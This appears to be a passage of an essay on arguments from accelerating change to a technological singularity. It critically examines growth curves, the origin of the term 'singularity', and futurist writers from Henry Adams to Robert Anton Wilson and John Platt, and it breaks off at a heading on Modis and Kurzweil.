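# The Law of Acceleration: Arguments from Accelerating Change to a Technological Singularity

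## What the acceleration argument says, and the growth curves it uses

Proponents of the acceleration argument list the great changes since life began, called milestones, such as the first cells or the printing press. They observe that the gaps between milestones have been shrinking and conclude that still faster change lies ahead. Many versions of the argument end in a technological singularity, a supposed future period of technological change too fast or too strange for people to follow. Most writers who predict a singularity expect machines more intelligent than humans to bring it about. The best-known version is the "law of accelerating returns" of the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, though others had discussed the pattern well before him.

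The futurist Robert Anton Wilson (1980) summarized the acceleration argument in *Human Intelligence Increase*. He wrote that intelligence has been growing more rapidly ever since life began. Major changes were at first billions of years apart, then millions, then thousands. After the scientific revolution of about 1600 they came every century, and later every generation. Wilson told his readers to expect them every decade from then on.

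### The argument in four steps

Wilson's lines run an observation and a forecast together. Getting from one to the other takes four steps:

1. The history of life, intelligence and technology contains a series of milestones with approximate dates.
2. The gap from one milestone to the next has tended to shrink.
3. A lasting cause produced the shrinking, usually a feedback in which each advance makes the next one easier.
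4. So the gaps will go on shrinking, and a curve through the past milestones gives the pace to expect.

The pattern supports very little without a cause to explain it. A dropped ball bounces at shorter and shorter intervals, each a roughly constant fraction of the one before, and someone looking only at the intervals might predict that it will keep bouncing faster and faster. We know that it will come to rest because we know the intervals shorten as the ball loses energy at each impact. The acceleration argument needs the opposite kind of mechanism, one that builds up as it runs.

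The systems theorist Francis Heylighen describes a typical feedback loop in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*. He argues that more efficient tools and institutions yield more goods, let people develop, test and communicate new ideas with less effort, and leave them more time and energy for research. Some of that research improves tools and means of communication, and the loop begins again. This feedback is plausible, but even a real feedback can be too weak to shorten the gaps. Compound interest is also a feedback, yet at a fixed rate money takes as long to double the tenth time as the first.

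Inferring a growth curve from the gaps between milestones also relies on an unstated assumption about how much growth each milestone represents, because a milestone is an event and a growth curve describes a quantity. If each milestone marks a doubling of knowledge, for example, shrinking gaps mean that knowledge grows faster than compound growth at a fixed rate. If each marks the same fixed addition to knowledge, compound growth at a fixed rate is enough to shrink the gaps. A quantity with a constant doubling time of 50 years takes 50 years to go from 1 unit to 2, about 29 years to go from 2 to 3, and about 21 to go from 3 to 4.

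### Four growth curves

Four growth curves recur in the literature, and they are easiest to compare by their doubling times. In the table, x is the growing quantity, t is time in years and x₀ is the starting value. The exponential, double exponential and hyperbolic examples all take 50 years to double for the first time. The logistic example starts at 1 per cent of its ceiling and has the same k as the exponential.

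| Curve | Formula | Rate of growth | Successive doubling times (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | x = x₀e^(kt) | dx/dt = kx | 50, 50, 50, 50, … |
| Double exponential | x = x₀^(e^(bt)), with x₀ = 2 | dx/dt = bx ln x | 50, 29.2, 20.8, 16.1, … |
| Hyperbolic | x = C/(T − t) | dx/dt = x²/C | 50, 25, 12.5, 6.25, … |
| Logistic | x = K/(1 + e^(−k(t − m))) | dx/dt = kx(1 − x/K) | 50.7, 51.5, 53.1, 56.6, 65.2, 95.9, then no more |

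In exponential growth, as with compound interest, a quantity grows in proportion to its own size, so its percentage growth rate and doubling time stay constant. In double exponential growth, the percentage rate itself grows exponentially; in the example, it doubles every 50 years. The doubling times shrink, but more and more slowly, and the quantity is still finite at any date.

Hyperbolic growth reaches infinity at a finite date, called a finite-time singularity. Take a quantity that follows C/(T − t), where C sets the scale and T is a fixed date, and suppose that 100 years remain until T. The quantity doubles each time the remaining time halves, so the first doubling takes 50 years, the second 25 and the third 12.5. Infinitely many doublings fit into the century, and at year 100 the formula gives infinity. By then, a quantity with a fixed 50-year doubling time has only quadrupled, and the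 double exponential in the table has grown eightfold. At year 50, however, all three had exactly doubled, so an observer who knew only the values at years 0 and 50 could not have told them apart.

The same example shows why a hyperbola can be hard to take literally. Its growth rate is 1 per cent a year when 100 years remain, 2 per cent when 50 remain and 10 per cent when 10 remain, which is fast but imaginable. But the tenth doubling takes about five weeks, and the twentieth takes 50 minutes.

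The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives a test for whether a growing quantity reaches infinity at a finite date. Suppose the quantity grows at a rate f(x) that is always positive and depends only on its present size x. A small gain dx then takes time dx/f(x), and the climb from x₀ to infinity takes the integral of 1/f(x) over that range. If the integral is finite, the curve has a finite-time singularity. For the hyperbola, f(x) is x²/C and the integral is C/x₀, which in the example is the expected 100 years. For the exponential, the integral is a logarithm, which grows without limit, so the quantity never reaches infinity. For the double exponential, the integral is the logarithm of a logarithm, which grows extremely slowly but also without limit.

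Growth that is faster than exponential is easily confused with growth that becomes infinite at a finite date, because economists usually model growth with the equation dx/dt = kx^r. In that equation, an exponent of exactly 1 gives exponential growth, and any exponent above 1 gives growth that is faster than exponential and reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that under other formulas growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. Suppose that a measure grows by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after. If the growth rate keeps rising by 10 points a month, the measure follows roughly e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and always remains finite, even though its growth looks like the run-up to a singularity.

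So shrinking gaps alone do not imply a date at which anything becomes infinite. The gaps must also shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite, as they do when each is a constant fraction of the one before. Wilson's figures are too loose to show whether this happens, because several different curves would fit them. In round numbers, his early gaps shrink by a factor of a thousand at a time, then by ten from millennia to centuries, and then by three or four at most at each of the steps to generations and decades.

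### The S-curve and its early part

The logistic curve, or S-curve, came out of the study of population. Thomas Malthus assumed in 1798 that population grows exponentially. The Belgian demographer Pierre François Verhulst later added a carrying capacity, the largest population that the environment can sustain, as ThatsMaths' *A Simple Growth Function* (2013) recounts. In the table, K is this ceiling and m is the date when the quantity x reaches half of it. The factor (1 − x/K) in the growth rate makes the curve level off. While x is tiny compared with K, the factor is almost 1 and the curve is almost exponential. As x approaches K, the factor falls towards zero and growth stops.

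The early part of a logistic curve is useless for finding the ceiling because it is so close to an exponential. When an exponential reaches 1 per cent of the ceiling, a logistic curve that started out along it is 1 per cent lower. If the ceiling were ten times higher, the gap would be a tenth of a per cent. Someone whose measurements have an error of 10 per cent cannot tell these cases apart, even though the ceilings differ tenfold. The gap reaches 10 per cent only when the quantity reaches a tenth of its ceiling, which is about 160 years before the logistic's midpoint if the initial doubling time is 50 years. A statistician who refits the exponential as new data come in will notice the bend even later, because the refitted curve follows part of the bend.

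Neither critics nor enthusiasts can tell from smooth exponential growth alone whether it is the start of an S-curve, or how close the ceiling is. The same problem applies to faster curves. Ord notes that hyperbolic growth, like exponential growth, can describe the start of a process very well and fail later, and that a damping term too small to matter at first can flatten it in the same way. As the table shows, the doubling times of a simple logistic curve lengthen from the start, though imperceptibly at first. If measurements show doubling times getting shorter, a simple S-curve is therefore the wrong description of that period, though growth may still reach a ceiling later.

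When one technology levels off and a faster one replaces it, their combined progress can accelerate even though each follows an S-curve. Heylighen mentions a model of this kind, "logistic escalation", in which successive S-curves become shorter and steeper up to a singularity. Whether a ceiling stops progress altogether or only stops one technology therefore depends on what comes next, which cannot be predicted from the old technology's curve.

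### Reading the plots

Writers on acceleration rely heavily on charts, and the same data can look explosive or placid depending on the axes.

On a linear plot, equal distances represent equal amounts, so a straight line means that the quantity gains the same amount every year. Exponential, double exponential and hyperbolic growth all curve upward, as does the lower half of a logistic curve, so this is the worst plot for telling them apart. Exponential growth has the same percentage rate throughout and therefore no turning point, but on a linear plot it appears to have a "knee" where slow growth suddenly becomes fast. Stretching or squeezing the vertical axis moves the knee.

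A semi-logarithmic plot has a linear time axis and a vertical axis on which equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. A straight line means exponential growth, with a constant doubling time, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. Double exponential and hyperbolic curves bend upward even on this plot, so it shows whether a quantity is growing faster than exponentially. A logistic curve is almost straight at first and then levels off.

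Whether growth looks exponential can depend on what is measured, as Ord illustrates with chess. Chess programs have improved along a roughly straight line in Elo points, the scale programmers use to rate them. But an Elo rating is essentially the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, which gives the odds of one player beating another, and the same improvement is exponential by that measure. "Intelligence" and "complexity" have no agreed unit, so a claim that either grows exponentially may only reflect the choice of measure.

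On a log-log plot, equal distances along either axis represent equal ratios, and a straight line means that one quantity is proportional to a power of the other. A hyperbola appears as a straight line if the horizontal axis shows the years remaining until T, because each tenfold cut in the time left brings a tenfold rise in the quantity. Charts of milestones commonly use a similar plot, with years before the present on the horizontal axis and the gap to the next milestone on the vertical axis. A straight line with a slope of 1 then means that each gap is the same fraction of the time between its milestone and the present. Events 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago would fit such a line, because the gaps of 900 and 90 years are each nine tenths of the time from the earlier event to the present.

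A logarithmic axis has no zero, so anyone drawing a log-log chart of growth over time must choose a date to count from, and that choice affects whether the line is straight. For example, a hyperbola that becomes infinite at year 100 reaches 1, 10 and 100 times its starting value at years 0, 90 and 99. Those points are 100, 10 and 1 years from year 100, so they form a straight line if that is the reference date. If the reference date is year 110 instead, they are 110, 20 and 11 years away. The first tenfold rise then goes with a 5.5-fold cut in the time left and the second with a cut of less than twofold, so the line becomes a steep curve. The ten-year change shifts the latest point on the chart far more than the earliest, which barely moves.

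### Three meanings of "singularity"

In the mathematical sense used here, a singularity is a point where an otherwise finite and continuous function becomes infinite. Heylighen adds that quantitative extrapolation must break down there. The singularity is a property of the formula, and people who use such formulas seldom take the infinity literally. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects it to happen. They expect the model to stop matching reality before the critical date, much as physicists treat a singularity in a model as a sign that the model is missing something.

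The infinity also need not be dramatic. Ord imagines a machine whose mean time between failures rises to infinity on a certain date. The share of tasks it gets right reaches 100 per cent on that date, so the singularity appears in only one of the two measures.

The word "singularity" entered the discussion of human history through the mathematician John von Neumann, or at least through his friend and colleague Stanislaw Ulam. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary for the American Mathematical Society, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever accelerating progress of technology and the changes in human life. He wrote that these seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form.

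The words are Ulam's, though later writers often quote them as von Neumann's own. Ulam puts quotation marks around the remark of von Neumann's that comes immediately before the sentence about the singularity, but not around that sentence itself, and he doesn't date the conversation or say who contributed what. When he sent a first draft of the obituary to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer at the end of December, Ulam (1957) explained that he had written it in haste to meet a deadline, though there would be time for changes. The published sentence is decent evidence that the two men discussed the idea, but weak evidence for von Neumann's exact wording.

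The remark describes only accelerating change that "gives the appearance" of approaching a limit. It includes no date, growth curve or thinking machine, so it isn't a forecast. Read strictly, the term "essential singularity" also fits a growth formula poorly. The infinity in C/(T − t) is a pole, where the values grow without bound, whereas a function near an essential singularity comes arbitrarily close to every possible value. Ulam may have chosen the adjective for that reason, or just for emphasis. On the next page he describes how von Neumann's knowledge of history shaped his view of coming events by "a sort of analytic continuation", the method of extending a function beyond the region where it was first known. That method can fail at a singularity, which suggests that the remark was about the limits of foresight at least as much as about speed. Ulam says that most of von Neumann's guesses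 about the Second World War were amazingly correct, but that his fear of another calamity almost immediately afterwards proved wrong.

Most people today use "the singularity" to mean the arrival of machines more intelligent than humans, often together with the statistician I. J. Good's idea that such machines would design still better ones in an "intelligence explosion". This could happen without any formula reaching infinity. Computers might become more intelligent than people while every curve in the table above grew only exponentially, or even while progress slowed. A finite-time singularity can also occur in a formula that has nothing to do with machines, such as a hyperbola fitted to world population.

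The date at which a fitted hyperbola becomes infinite applies only to the quantity plotted, such as population, output or the frequency of milestones. Using it to predict when machines will reach superhuman intelligence requires a separate premise about how that quantity is connected to machine intelligence, which even a close fit does not supply.

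## The law of acceleration in futurist writing up to the 1980s

Wilson began his 1980 article in *Future Life*, an American popular magazine, with the forecast that the next 40 years would change human life more than the previous 4,000 had. To support it, he cited older writers spanning nearly a century, each of whom he took to have found part of a single process. He did not plot any quantity or fit a curve.

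### Wilson's chain of sources

Wilson called the process I², and the letter stood for three things. The first was information increase, the growth of knowledge and of the means to store and share it. The second was intelligence intensification, a phrase he borrowed from the psychologist Timothy Leary. The third was the "I" of the ego, because he thought that each new technology also changes how people see themselves. Intelligence intensification is the vaguest of these. He argued that hunter-gatherers did not need the variety of intelligence that the Greeks of Plato's age needed, and that the Renaissance and the Industrial Revolution demanded still more kinds. This argument is about the skills a society requires, and he offered no measurement to show that people had become more intelligent.

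This line of thought starts in the 1890s with the American historian Henry Adams and his brother Brooks, who both held that economic and technological forces drive social change and that politics is only a symptom. Henry supplied the "law of acceleration". Brooks observed that the centre of the world's capital had moved westward from Babylon through Greece and Rome to London, and he expected New York to be next. In 1918 the military engineer C. H. Douglas added the "increment of association", the idea that organized people can accomplish more together than singly, and the "cultural heritage", the tools and ideas that each generation inherits from the last. As Wilson put it, a tribal society could not have built the Parthenon even if an architect of genius had been born into it.

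In 1921 another engineer, Alfred Korzybski, named this inheritance "time-binding". He attributed it to the human capacity for ever more inclusive symbols, from speech to writing to mathematics, and described its growth as the geometrical progression 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64. The designer Buckminster Fuller then contributed "synergy", in which a combination does more than its parts would separately. Fuller regarded the mind as self-augmenting because two ideas put together yield a third.

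The later steps in the argument are weaker. The physicist Erwin Schrödinger observed in 1944 that living things build up order while the matter around them runs down. Claude Shannon and Norbert Wiener, the founders of information theory and cybernetics, then expressed the information in a message as negative entropy, entropy being the physicist's measure of disorder. Wilson combined these ideas and concluded that the progress from grunts to computers is part of life's general movement away from chaos. He was wrong to exempt life from the second law of thermodynamics, since organisms maintain their own order by adding more disorder to their surroundings. Shannon's quantity also measures how unpredictable a message is, so a string of random letters scores higher than a page of physics. Neither Schrödinger's observation nor Shannon's measure implies that knowledge must grow at any particular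 rate. Leary added the idea that the hardier genes migrate westward, against the Earth's rotation, and were gathering on the American West Coast ready to leave for space. Even if there were evidence for that, it would concern where change happens, not how fast.

Apart from Adams, only Korzybski and Fuller discuss pace, and their versions imply different curves. If the terms of Korzybski's progression follow one another at equal intervals, it is ordinary exponential growth. Such growth can bring milestones closer together, but it cannot reproduce Wilson's sequence, which requires the doubling time itself to shorten. Wilson's sequence has leaps every century around 1600 and every decade in 1980, so under exponential growth the pace would double about every 115 years. At that rate, leaps in 2000 BC would have come once every few hundred billion years, which is much longer than the universe has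 existed.

Fuller's version of the law could produce hyperbolic growth. If every pair of ideas can produce a new one, the number of possible combinations grows roughly as the square of the number of ideas, and a quantity that grows at a rate proportional to its own square grows hyperbolically. The weak point is that somebody has to try the combinations. A thousand ideas make about 500,000 pairs and a million ideas make about 500 billion, so beyond some point the rate of new ideas depends on the number of thinkers and hardly at all on the number of pairs.

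The figures in the article mostly support Korzybski. Wilson reported that O. R. Bontrager had collected scores of graphs of technical change, all of which approximated the simple geometrical progression. He also wrote that world capital grows by about 2 per cent a year and so doubles about every 25 years. Doubling at that rate actually takes 35 years, but the doubling time is constant in either case, as in a geometrical progression. Wilson gave no figures to support his last step, from a leap every generation to a leap every decade, although he assumed it in his forecasts for 1980 to 2020, which ranged from longevity pills to cities in space.

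### Henry Adams's square roots

Wilson called Adams's law "not quite accurate" and its mathematics wild, but he also misreported it. In Wilson's account, Adams assumed 90,000 years from the dawn of *Homo erectus* to the scientific revolution of about 1600, and then 300 years, the square root of 90,000, to the next jump, completed around 1900 with quantum theory and the discovery of radium. According to Wilson, Adams then took the square root again and expected the following jump in roughly 22½ years, around June 1922, although the square root of 300 is about 17.3.

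Adams worked out the rule in "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", an essay dated January 1909 and published after his death in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma* (1919). He supposed that human thought passes through phases, as water passes from ice to liquid to steam, and that the average motion of each phase is the square of the motion before it, as in the series 6, 36, 1,296. He applied the same rule to time. He dated the Mechanical Phase, the age of Galileo and Newton, from 1600 to 1900, a span of 300 years. The Religious Phase before it must have lasted 300 squared, or 90,000, years. The Electric Phase after it would last the square root of 300, which he rounded to seventeen and a half years, and would end in 1917. Another square root gave about four years for a last, Ethereal Phase, so he put the limit of what thought could achieve at 1921.

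Wilson's 22½ years may be a misremembered sum of the last two phases, which come to 21½. His mistake that matters more to the argument is saying that Adams started from two known intervals and noticed that one was the square root of the other. Adams started from 300 years and squared it to get 90,000, so the fit between the two numbers is no evidence for the rule. He did have some outside support for the result, since he thought few anthropologists would accept less than 100,000 years since the beginning of human thought. But squaring again would give 8.1 billion years for the earlier phase of animal instinct, nearly twice the age of the Earth.

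The rule's results also depend on the unit of time. The square root of three centuries is 1.73 centuries, or 173 years, while the square root of the same period in months, 3,600, is 60 months, or five years. The Electric Phase therefore ends in 1917 if the calculation uses years, 2073 if it uses centuries, and 1905 if it uses months. The predictions of a law of nature cannot depend on the choice of unit. The formula also does not produce the limit that Adams drew from it. He ended the sequence in 1921 because he had no phase to put after the Ethereal, but repeated square roots of a number greater than 1 approach 1, so later phases would each last about a year and continue forever.

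Adams did test how much the answer depended on when the Mechanical Phase ended. He wrote that if it lasted until 2000, the Ethereal Phase would end in about 2025. His arithmetic is right, because the square root of 400 is 20 and the square root of 20 is about 4½. He called a difference of this size negligible, which it is on the scale of 90,000 years, but it moves the supposed limit of thought by more than a century.

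It is hard to judge how literally he meant any of this. He described the law of squares as a "momentary refuge" for a historian waiting for physicists to find something better. Five years earlier, in *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), a chapter of his autobiography, he had introduced the same formula with the remark that "any other formula would do as well". That chapter is the better source for what he had observed. He estimated that the power the world drew from coal had doubled about every ten years between 1840 and 1900. As a check, he took the 30,000 horsepower of an ocean steamer of 1905 and halved it for each decade back to 1835, which gave 234 horsepower, a figure he accepted as close enough.

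Doubling every ten years is fast exponential growth, but the rate of growth is constant. Adams's claim that the rate itself increased depends on centuries for which he had no statistics. He wrote that the statistician fails before about 1820, so theory may assume a doubling time of 50 or 25 years for the eighteenth century, and the choice "matters little until the acceleration itself is admitted". He was surely right that people in 1700 were not doubling their use of power every decade. But a slow period followed by a fast one shows only that growth sped up once, at about the time of the steam engine, and it would take several successive shortenings of the doubling time to suggest a law.

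Adams did not share Wilson's optimism. In 1910 he based a second theory of history on the second law of thermodynamics, as Burich recounts in *Henry Adams, the Second Law of Thermodynamics, and the Course of History* (1987), and offered the disorder of modern civilization as proof that decay was already far advanced. He used the law to show society running down, although Wilson's chain, which begins with Adams, ends by using the same principle to show life moving towards order. Adams also left the outcome of the acceleration open. He thought that 1921 might be followed by an indefinitely long stationary period of the kind John Stuart Mill had foreseen, or by human control of forces on a cosmic scale.

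### The doubling of knowledge

Adams had made up his early doubling times and said so. A set of apparently researched doubling times began circulating a few years before Wilson took up the subject. The 1980 article does not include them, but Wilson made them famous in *Right Where You Are Sitting Now* (1982). He called the scientific facts known in AD 1 "one jesus", after Jesus, and gave the dates at which the total had doubled. The first three columns of the table are Wilson's, and the last two are derived from them.

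| Date | Units of knowledge | Years since the last doubling | Factor by which the gap shrank | Implied growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD 1 | 1 | | | |
| 1500 | 2 | 1,500 | | 0.05% |
| 1750 | 4 | 250 | 6 | 0.3% |
| 1900 | 8 | 150 | 1.7 | 0.5% |
| 1950 | 16 | 50 | 3 | 1.4% |
| 1960 | 32 | 10 | 5 | 7.2% |
| 1967 | 64 | 7 | 1.4 | 10.4% |
| 1973 | 128 | 6 | 1.2 | 12.2% |

The gaps get shorter every time, as the acceleration argument requires, but they follow no constant law. The factors in the fourth column would all be 2 on a hyperbola, all be 1 on an exponential, and fall steadily towards 1 on a double exponential. The actual factors fall, rise twice and fall again.

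Wilson saw no reason to think the acceleration had stopped, and he put the next doublings at 1978–79 and 1982. These dates roughly follow if each gap shrinks by the same factor as the last, from seven years to six. If the gaps kept shrinking by that factor forever, the remaining ones would add up to only 36 years, and knowledge would become infinite in 2009. With the hyperbola's factor of 2, the date would be 1979, and with the average factor for the whole series, about 2.5, it would be 1977. Both of those years had already passed when the book appeared.

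The series predates Wilson. In *Robert Anton Wilson's "Jumping Jesus Phenomenon"* (2016), the blogger who writes as Overweening Generalist traced it to Alvin Silverstein's 1979 book on human immortality, *Conquest of Death*. In the quoted passage, Silverstein assumes "an arbitrary single unit of knowledge" for AD 1 and goes through the doublings of 1500, 1750 and 1900. According to Overweening Generalist, Silverstein drew on a 1973 study by the French economist Georges Anderla for the OECD.

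Anderla's study counted documents, and the summary written for Brazilian information scientists, *Georges Anderla e a informação em 1985* (Marchesi, 1977), gives figures for journals, articles, reports, conferences and working scientists. World output of scientific and technical documents grew by an average of 10.6 per cent a year between 1957 and 1971, or slightly more than fourfold over the period. At that rate, output doubles in just under seven years, which is very close to the gap Wilson gives for 1960 to 1967. The most recent part of the series therefore looks like a count of publications.

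The early part of Wilson's series cannot be a count of scientific journals, because nobody was publishing them in AD 1 or in 1500, and Marchesi reports no figure from before the middle of the eighteenth century. From then on, according to the study, the number of journals rose tenfold every 50 years, from 10 in about 1750 to 100 in 1800, 1,000 in 1850 and 10,000 in 1900. The number therefore doubled every 15 years, or ten times in all, while knowledge in Wilson's series doubled once over the same period. Journal counts show no acceleration between 1750 and 1900 and a slowdown afterwards, since Anderla's estimate for about 1970 was between 30,000 and 100,000 journals, and the old trend would have led to 250,000.

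The sharpest break in the table, from growth of 1.4 per cent a year before 1950 to 7.2 per cent after it, may therefore come from a change in what was measured. If the older entries reflect somebody's impression of how much people knew, and the newer ones count how much they printed, the doubling time would fall abruptly where the two measures meet even if neither quantity had accelerated.

Anderla forecast that yearly scientific output would rise four- to sixfold between 1970 and 1985, to about ten million documents. He disagreed with the many writers of the time who expected output to level off soon, and with those who believed it had already begun to. Some of his figures show growth speeding up. The world had about 10,000 scientists in 1800, 100,000 in 1900 and a million in 1950, so the second tenfold rise took half as long as the first. But from 1950 to about 1970, when there were 2.5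 million, the doubling time stayed at roughly 15 years.

Nobody in this line of borrowing explained what a unit of knowledge was. Wilson referred to known scientific facts and Silverstein to scientific and technological knowledge, but neither gave a rule for counting them. Counting documents is not the same as counting knowledge, since a fact that three teams publish counts as three documents, and a discovery that shows a hundred earlier papers to be mistaken adds one document and removes none. The OECD had the same problem when it tried to measure information. Godin (2008), in *The Information Economy*, recounts how its experts chose an article, an abstract or a report as the unit of information and spent years on a manual for measuring the whole field. National statisticians found the manual unworkable, and the organization never used it. Godin attributes the failure mainly to the lack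 of any conceptual framework for the statistics, and secondarily to the fuzziness of the concept of information.

### Jastrow, Russell and the history of life

Other writers of the decade looked for the trend in biology. In *The Enchanted Loom* (1981), the American astronomer Robert Jastrow argued that computers would soon match the human brain in capacity and size, and that people might then transfer their minds into them. He suggested that silicon might be the mature form of intelligent life in the universe. He presented this as continuing a "seemingly inexorable trend toward greater intelligence" among the higher animals, and wrote that, if the past is any guide, humanity is destined to have a more intelligent successor.

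A palaeontologist who reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books in April 1982 found the part about computers provocative and "conceivably correct in outline", but considered the part about evolution a failure. He objected that even a real biological trend would be no guide to technology, because it would depend on natural selection among organisms that reproduce, and computers do not reproduce. He also denied that the trend existed. Bacteria and blue-green algae were the only life for five-sixths of its history and changed little in appearance over that period, which Jastrow described as one of invisible progress. Most animals are insects, which have prospered without becoming more intelligent. He argued that life branches like a bush, and that the line leading to humans looks like a ladder only if the other branches are ignored.

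Jastrow could answer that he needed only one branch, since one is enough to produce an engineer. The reviewer's remarks on body size suggest why even this answer may fail. Animal lineages often grow larger over time, which biologists once took for a general tendency. If the ancestors start out small, random changes in size will also produce some large descendants, because there is more room to grow than to shrink. In a study of fossil clams that the reviewer cited, one lineage in six grew larger and the rest stayed the same size. The largest brain or body size reached so far can therefore keep rising without any force pushing it upwards. Without such a force, past records give no reason to expect the next one sooner.

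Jastrow's forecast about computers doesn't depend on his palaeontology. He argued that a machine with enough connected circuits could do what a brain does, and that miniaturization would make room for the circuits. That argument may be right or wrong, but three billion years of evolution don't strengthen it. The reviewer preferred to call the step from carbon to silicon a true discontinuity in the Earth's history.

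The British writer Peter Russell, who became known in the 1980s for *The Global Brain*, tried to explain what drives the acceleration. In *Feedback*, a chapter of his later book *Waking Up in Time*, he attributes it to positive feedback, which occurs whenever the present state of a system promotes its further growth. His example is a dollar invested at 10 per cent, which becomes $2.59 in ten years and about $13,780 in a hundred. The doubling time stays at a little over seven years, so the example cannot explain why doubling times should shorten.

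Russell's biological examples are better because they describe changes in the mechanism of change. When cells reproduced by splitting, a useful mutation stayed among the descendants of one cell. Sexual reproduction, which he dates to 1.5 billion years ago, mixed the genes of two parents in every generation. With multicellular bodies, from 1.4 billion years ago, new forms could evolve through the rearrangement of existing cell types, without the need for new ones. Nervous systems let an animal learn within its own lifetime. Steps like these could raise the growth rate, as the acceleration argument requires, and they are the most promising cause that any of these writers proposes.

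Russell's dates do not support his account very well. He claims that sexual reproduction made novelty arrive a thousand times faster, without naming a measure of novelty, and that multicellular life followed after only 100 million years. Yet he also writes that today's diversity of species evolved in the last tenth of the Earth's history, or roughly the last 450 million years. By his own figures, then, the two great accelerators came some 950 million years before the main burst of new species, and any feedback at work during that time did not shorten the delay.

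### Platt's case for a levelling-off

In support of accelerating change, Wilson quoted a calculation by John Platt that the speed of travel had increased a thousandfold since 1900 and the speed of communication ten-million-fold. Platt (1965), a biophysicist, had drawn the opposite conclusion from such figures in *The Step to Man*, arguing that modern change is a single transition, comparable to adolescence, and that much of it was about to end. He returned to the subject in *The Futurist* in 1981 under the title "The Acceleration of Evolution". The title alone does not show that he had changed his mind, since the earlier essay had also described his own time as probably the fastest period of change in human evolution, "either past or to come".

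Platt began from the same shrinking scales as Wilson. If the 200-foot height of the Rockefeller Chapel in Chicago represents two billion years of life, then the million years of humanity are a one-inch block on top of the chapel, 20,000 years of agriculture are a thick postage stamp on the block, and 400 years of science are the ink on the stamp. Platt expected the next great step within a generation or two, which on this scale is no more than the film of moisture on the ink. He did not expect a still shorter interval after that. He asked what more people could do in that direction once they had joined the whole world together by travel, communication and common danger. He thought the new way of life might then last for hundreds or thousands of years, as the old one had.

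Platt's evidence was a set of exponential curves that seemed to be approaching ceilings. The clearest case was travel speed. Locomotives first outran every animal about a century earlier, at 60 or 70 miles an hour, and by 1965 airliners flew at 600 miles an hour and astronauts circled the Earth at 17,000. A vehicle going faster than that leaves low orbit. Platt declared this acceleration finished, and for passengers he was right. Concorde flew at about twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003 and had no successor, and ordinary airliners are no faster now than in 1965. Wilson's figure of a thousandfold increase since 1900 is too high, because no crew had gone much faster than 25,000 miles an hour by 1980, about 250 times the speed of a fast train in 1900.

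Platt argued that once people could send sight and sound round the world within two seconds, little was left to do in communication except extend the networks. He was right about delay, since signals cannot travel faster than light, but most of the later progress came from extending the networks. In 1965, sending a television picture across the Atlantic by satellite was very expensive, and the picture went from a few broadcasters to many viewers. After speed stopped improving, capacity grew and costs fell by enormous factors, which led to the internet and the mobile phone.

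Particle accelerators show how much such a verdict can depend on the measure. Their energy had risen by a factor of 100,000 in 35 years, from about 500,000 electron volts in the late 1920s to 50 billion in a machine under construction when Platt wrote. He doubted that the next 35 years could repeat this, because the machines were becoming too expensive. He was right if the measure is beam energy. The Tevatron near Chicago reached about 900 billion electron volts in the early 1990s, a gain of less than twentyfold, and the Large Hadron Collider has reached 6.8 trillion. He was also right that machines of this size would need international money and thousands of physicists.

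But physicists had learned to fire two beams at each other instead of one beam at a fixed target, which wastes far less of the energy. To produce collisions as violent as the Tevatron's with a single beam, an accelerator would have needed about 35,000 times the energy of Platt's 50-billion-volt machine. By that measure, colliding beams had kept the curve rising at most of its old pace for another three decades, despite limited budgets.

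Platt greatly underestimated how far computing would advance. He estimated that computers had improved by a factor of about 100,000 in 20 years, and described a student who spent two years on a calculation that, five years later, an electronic machine did in 14 minutes. He reported that designers foresaw a further factor of 10 or 100 but did not seem to expect another 100,000 in the next 20 years. Signals inside a computer cannot travel faster than light, and Platt thought computers were no longer very far from this limit. He also doubted that even a dramatic extension of computers' powers could change attitudes and ways of life as much as the existing machines already had.

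The figure for 20 years was roughly right for the largest machines. The fastest computer of 1985, the Cray-2, made nearly two billion calculations a second, about 600 times as many as the fastest of 1964. Platt mistook a period of slower growth for the approach to a plateau. The fastest machines are now several hundred billion times as fast as the fastest of 1964. The speed of light is a real limit, but the delay it causes depends on how far a signal has to travel. Engineers kept making the parts smaller, and later ran huge numbers of processors in parallel. Prices also fell. The palaeontologist who reviewed Jastrow described $10 calculators in New York shop windows in 1982 as a thousandfold advance on the $400 one he had bought ten years before.

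Platt's list was biased toward mature technologies, because a survey of existing technologies cannot include those not yet invented. He partly conceded this when he wrote that new areas of exponential progress might appear "again and again", but he thought that the limits on society's money would contain them. Writers on acceleration introduce the opposite bias when they cite whatever is growing fastest at the moment, as Wilson did with the speed of travel a decade after it had stopped rising.

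Wilson and Platt agreed about the growth of knowledge. Platt saw no end to it, and exempted science and biological technology from his levelling-off. He thought research would add to knowledge even faster once society was spending all it could afford on it. They disagreed about the effect on everyday life. Wilson thought each increase in knowledge brought another leap, while Platt thought the changes that reorganize a society, such as the replacement of the horse by the engine, happen only once.

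## How the milestones are chosen and whether their spacing means anything

Wilson and Platt worked with a handful of loosely dated stages, too few to test, but other writers drew up longer lists. The most famous is the "cosmic calendar" in *The Dragons of Eden* (1977), where the astronomer Carl Sagan compressed the history of the universe, then estimated at 15 billion years, into a single year. The Big Bang falls on 1 January, the Earth forms in mid-September, and the first humans appear at about 10:30 p.m. on 31 December. Each day on this calendar represents 41 million years, and each second represents 475 years.

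Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, cites Sagan's calendar as a case of accelerating change, because its dates get closer together from the first eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus) through vertebrates, mammals and primates to *Homo sapiens*. But Sagan printed the calendar as three tables at different scales: one for the months before December, one for the days of December, and one for the hours, minutes and seconds of the last day. The finer scales gave him room for more events. Magnifying the end of the year serves his purpose of showing how brief human history is very well, but it also makes the calendar a poor measure of the pace of change.

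### The lists of Modis and Kurzweil

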